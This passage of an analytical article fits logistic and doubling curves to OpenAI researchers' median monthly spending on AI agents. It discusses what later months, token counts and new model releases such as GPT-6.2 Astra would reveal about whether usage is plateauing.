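OpenAI's median could already be on such a curve. A logistic curve through $600 in August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October has a ceiling of $3,000 a day:

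| Month | Actual median | Doubling monthly from August | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about $150 | $150 | $46 |
| July | $162 | $300 | $176 |
| August | over $600 | $600 | $600 |
| September | $1,500 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| October | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| November | – | $4,800 | $2,820 |
| December | – | $9,600 | $2,950 |

The logistic curve comes close to July's figure, which was not used to fit it, while monthly doubling gives nearly twice the actual value. For June, monthly doubling is right and the logistic curve is far too low. The ceiling is very uncertain because three points are the fewest that can determine a logistic curve. If September's median had been $1,350, the ceiling would be about $4,100. If it had been $1,200, there would be no ceiling, because each of the three values would be exactly double the one before.

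A November median near $2,800 would support a ceiling close to current use, while one near $4,800 would support continued doubling. A median around $3,900 would mean that use had grown another 62%, which fits neither curve.

In October, use at the 90th percentile more than doubled, growing faster than in September. This is the opposite of what would normally happen if a shortage of chips or a company-wide cap were holding use down, because the heaviest users would hit the limit first and the median would start to catch up. The typical researcher may have slowed down for other reasons, such as running out of time to check results or of tasks worth delegating.

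Token counts would show whether a slowdown in use measured in dollars came only from lower prices. If OpenAI rationed agents or researchers had to wait for them, a slowdown would probably come from limited supply. If researchers could run as many agents as they liked and left capacity unused, the cause would more likely be researchers' limited attention or a lack of worthwhile tasks.

A new model can also raise the level at which use flattens out. After releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared 19 kinds of department among its business customers. Where the model's benchmark scores had improved most, the share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster, although the correlation was only 0.34. If each new model starts another S-shaped curve before the last one has flattened out, total use rises in steps, and a trend line through several steps can look exponential. OpenAI released GPT-6.2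 Astra in November. A sharp rise in December, the first full month after the release, followed by another plateau, would fit this stepped pattern better than either steady doubling or a single S-shaped curve.
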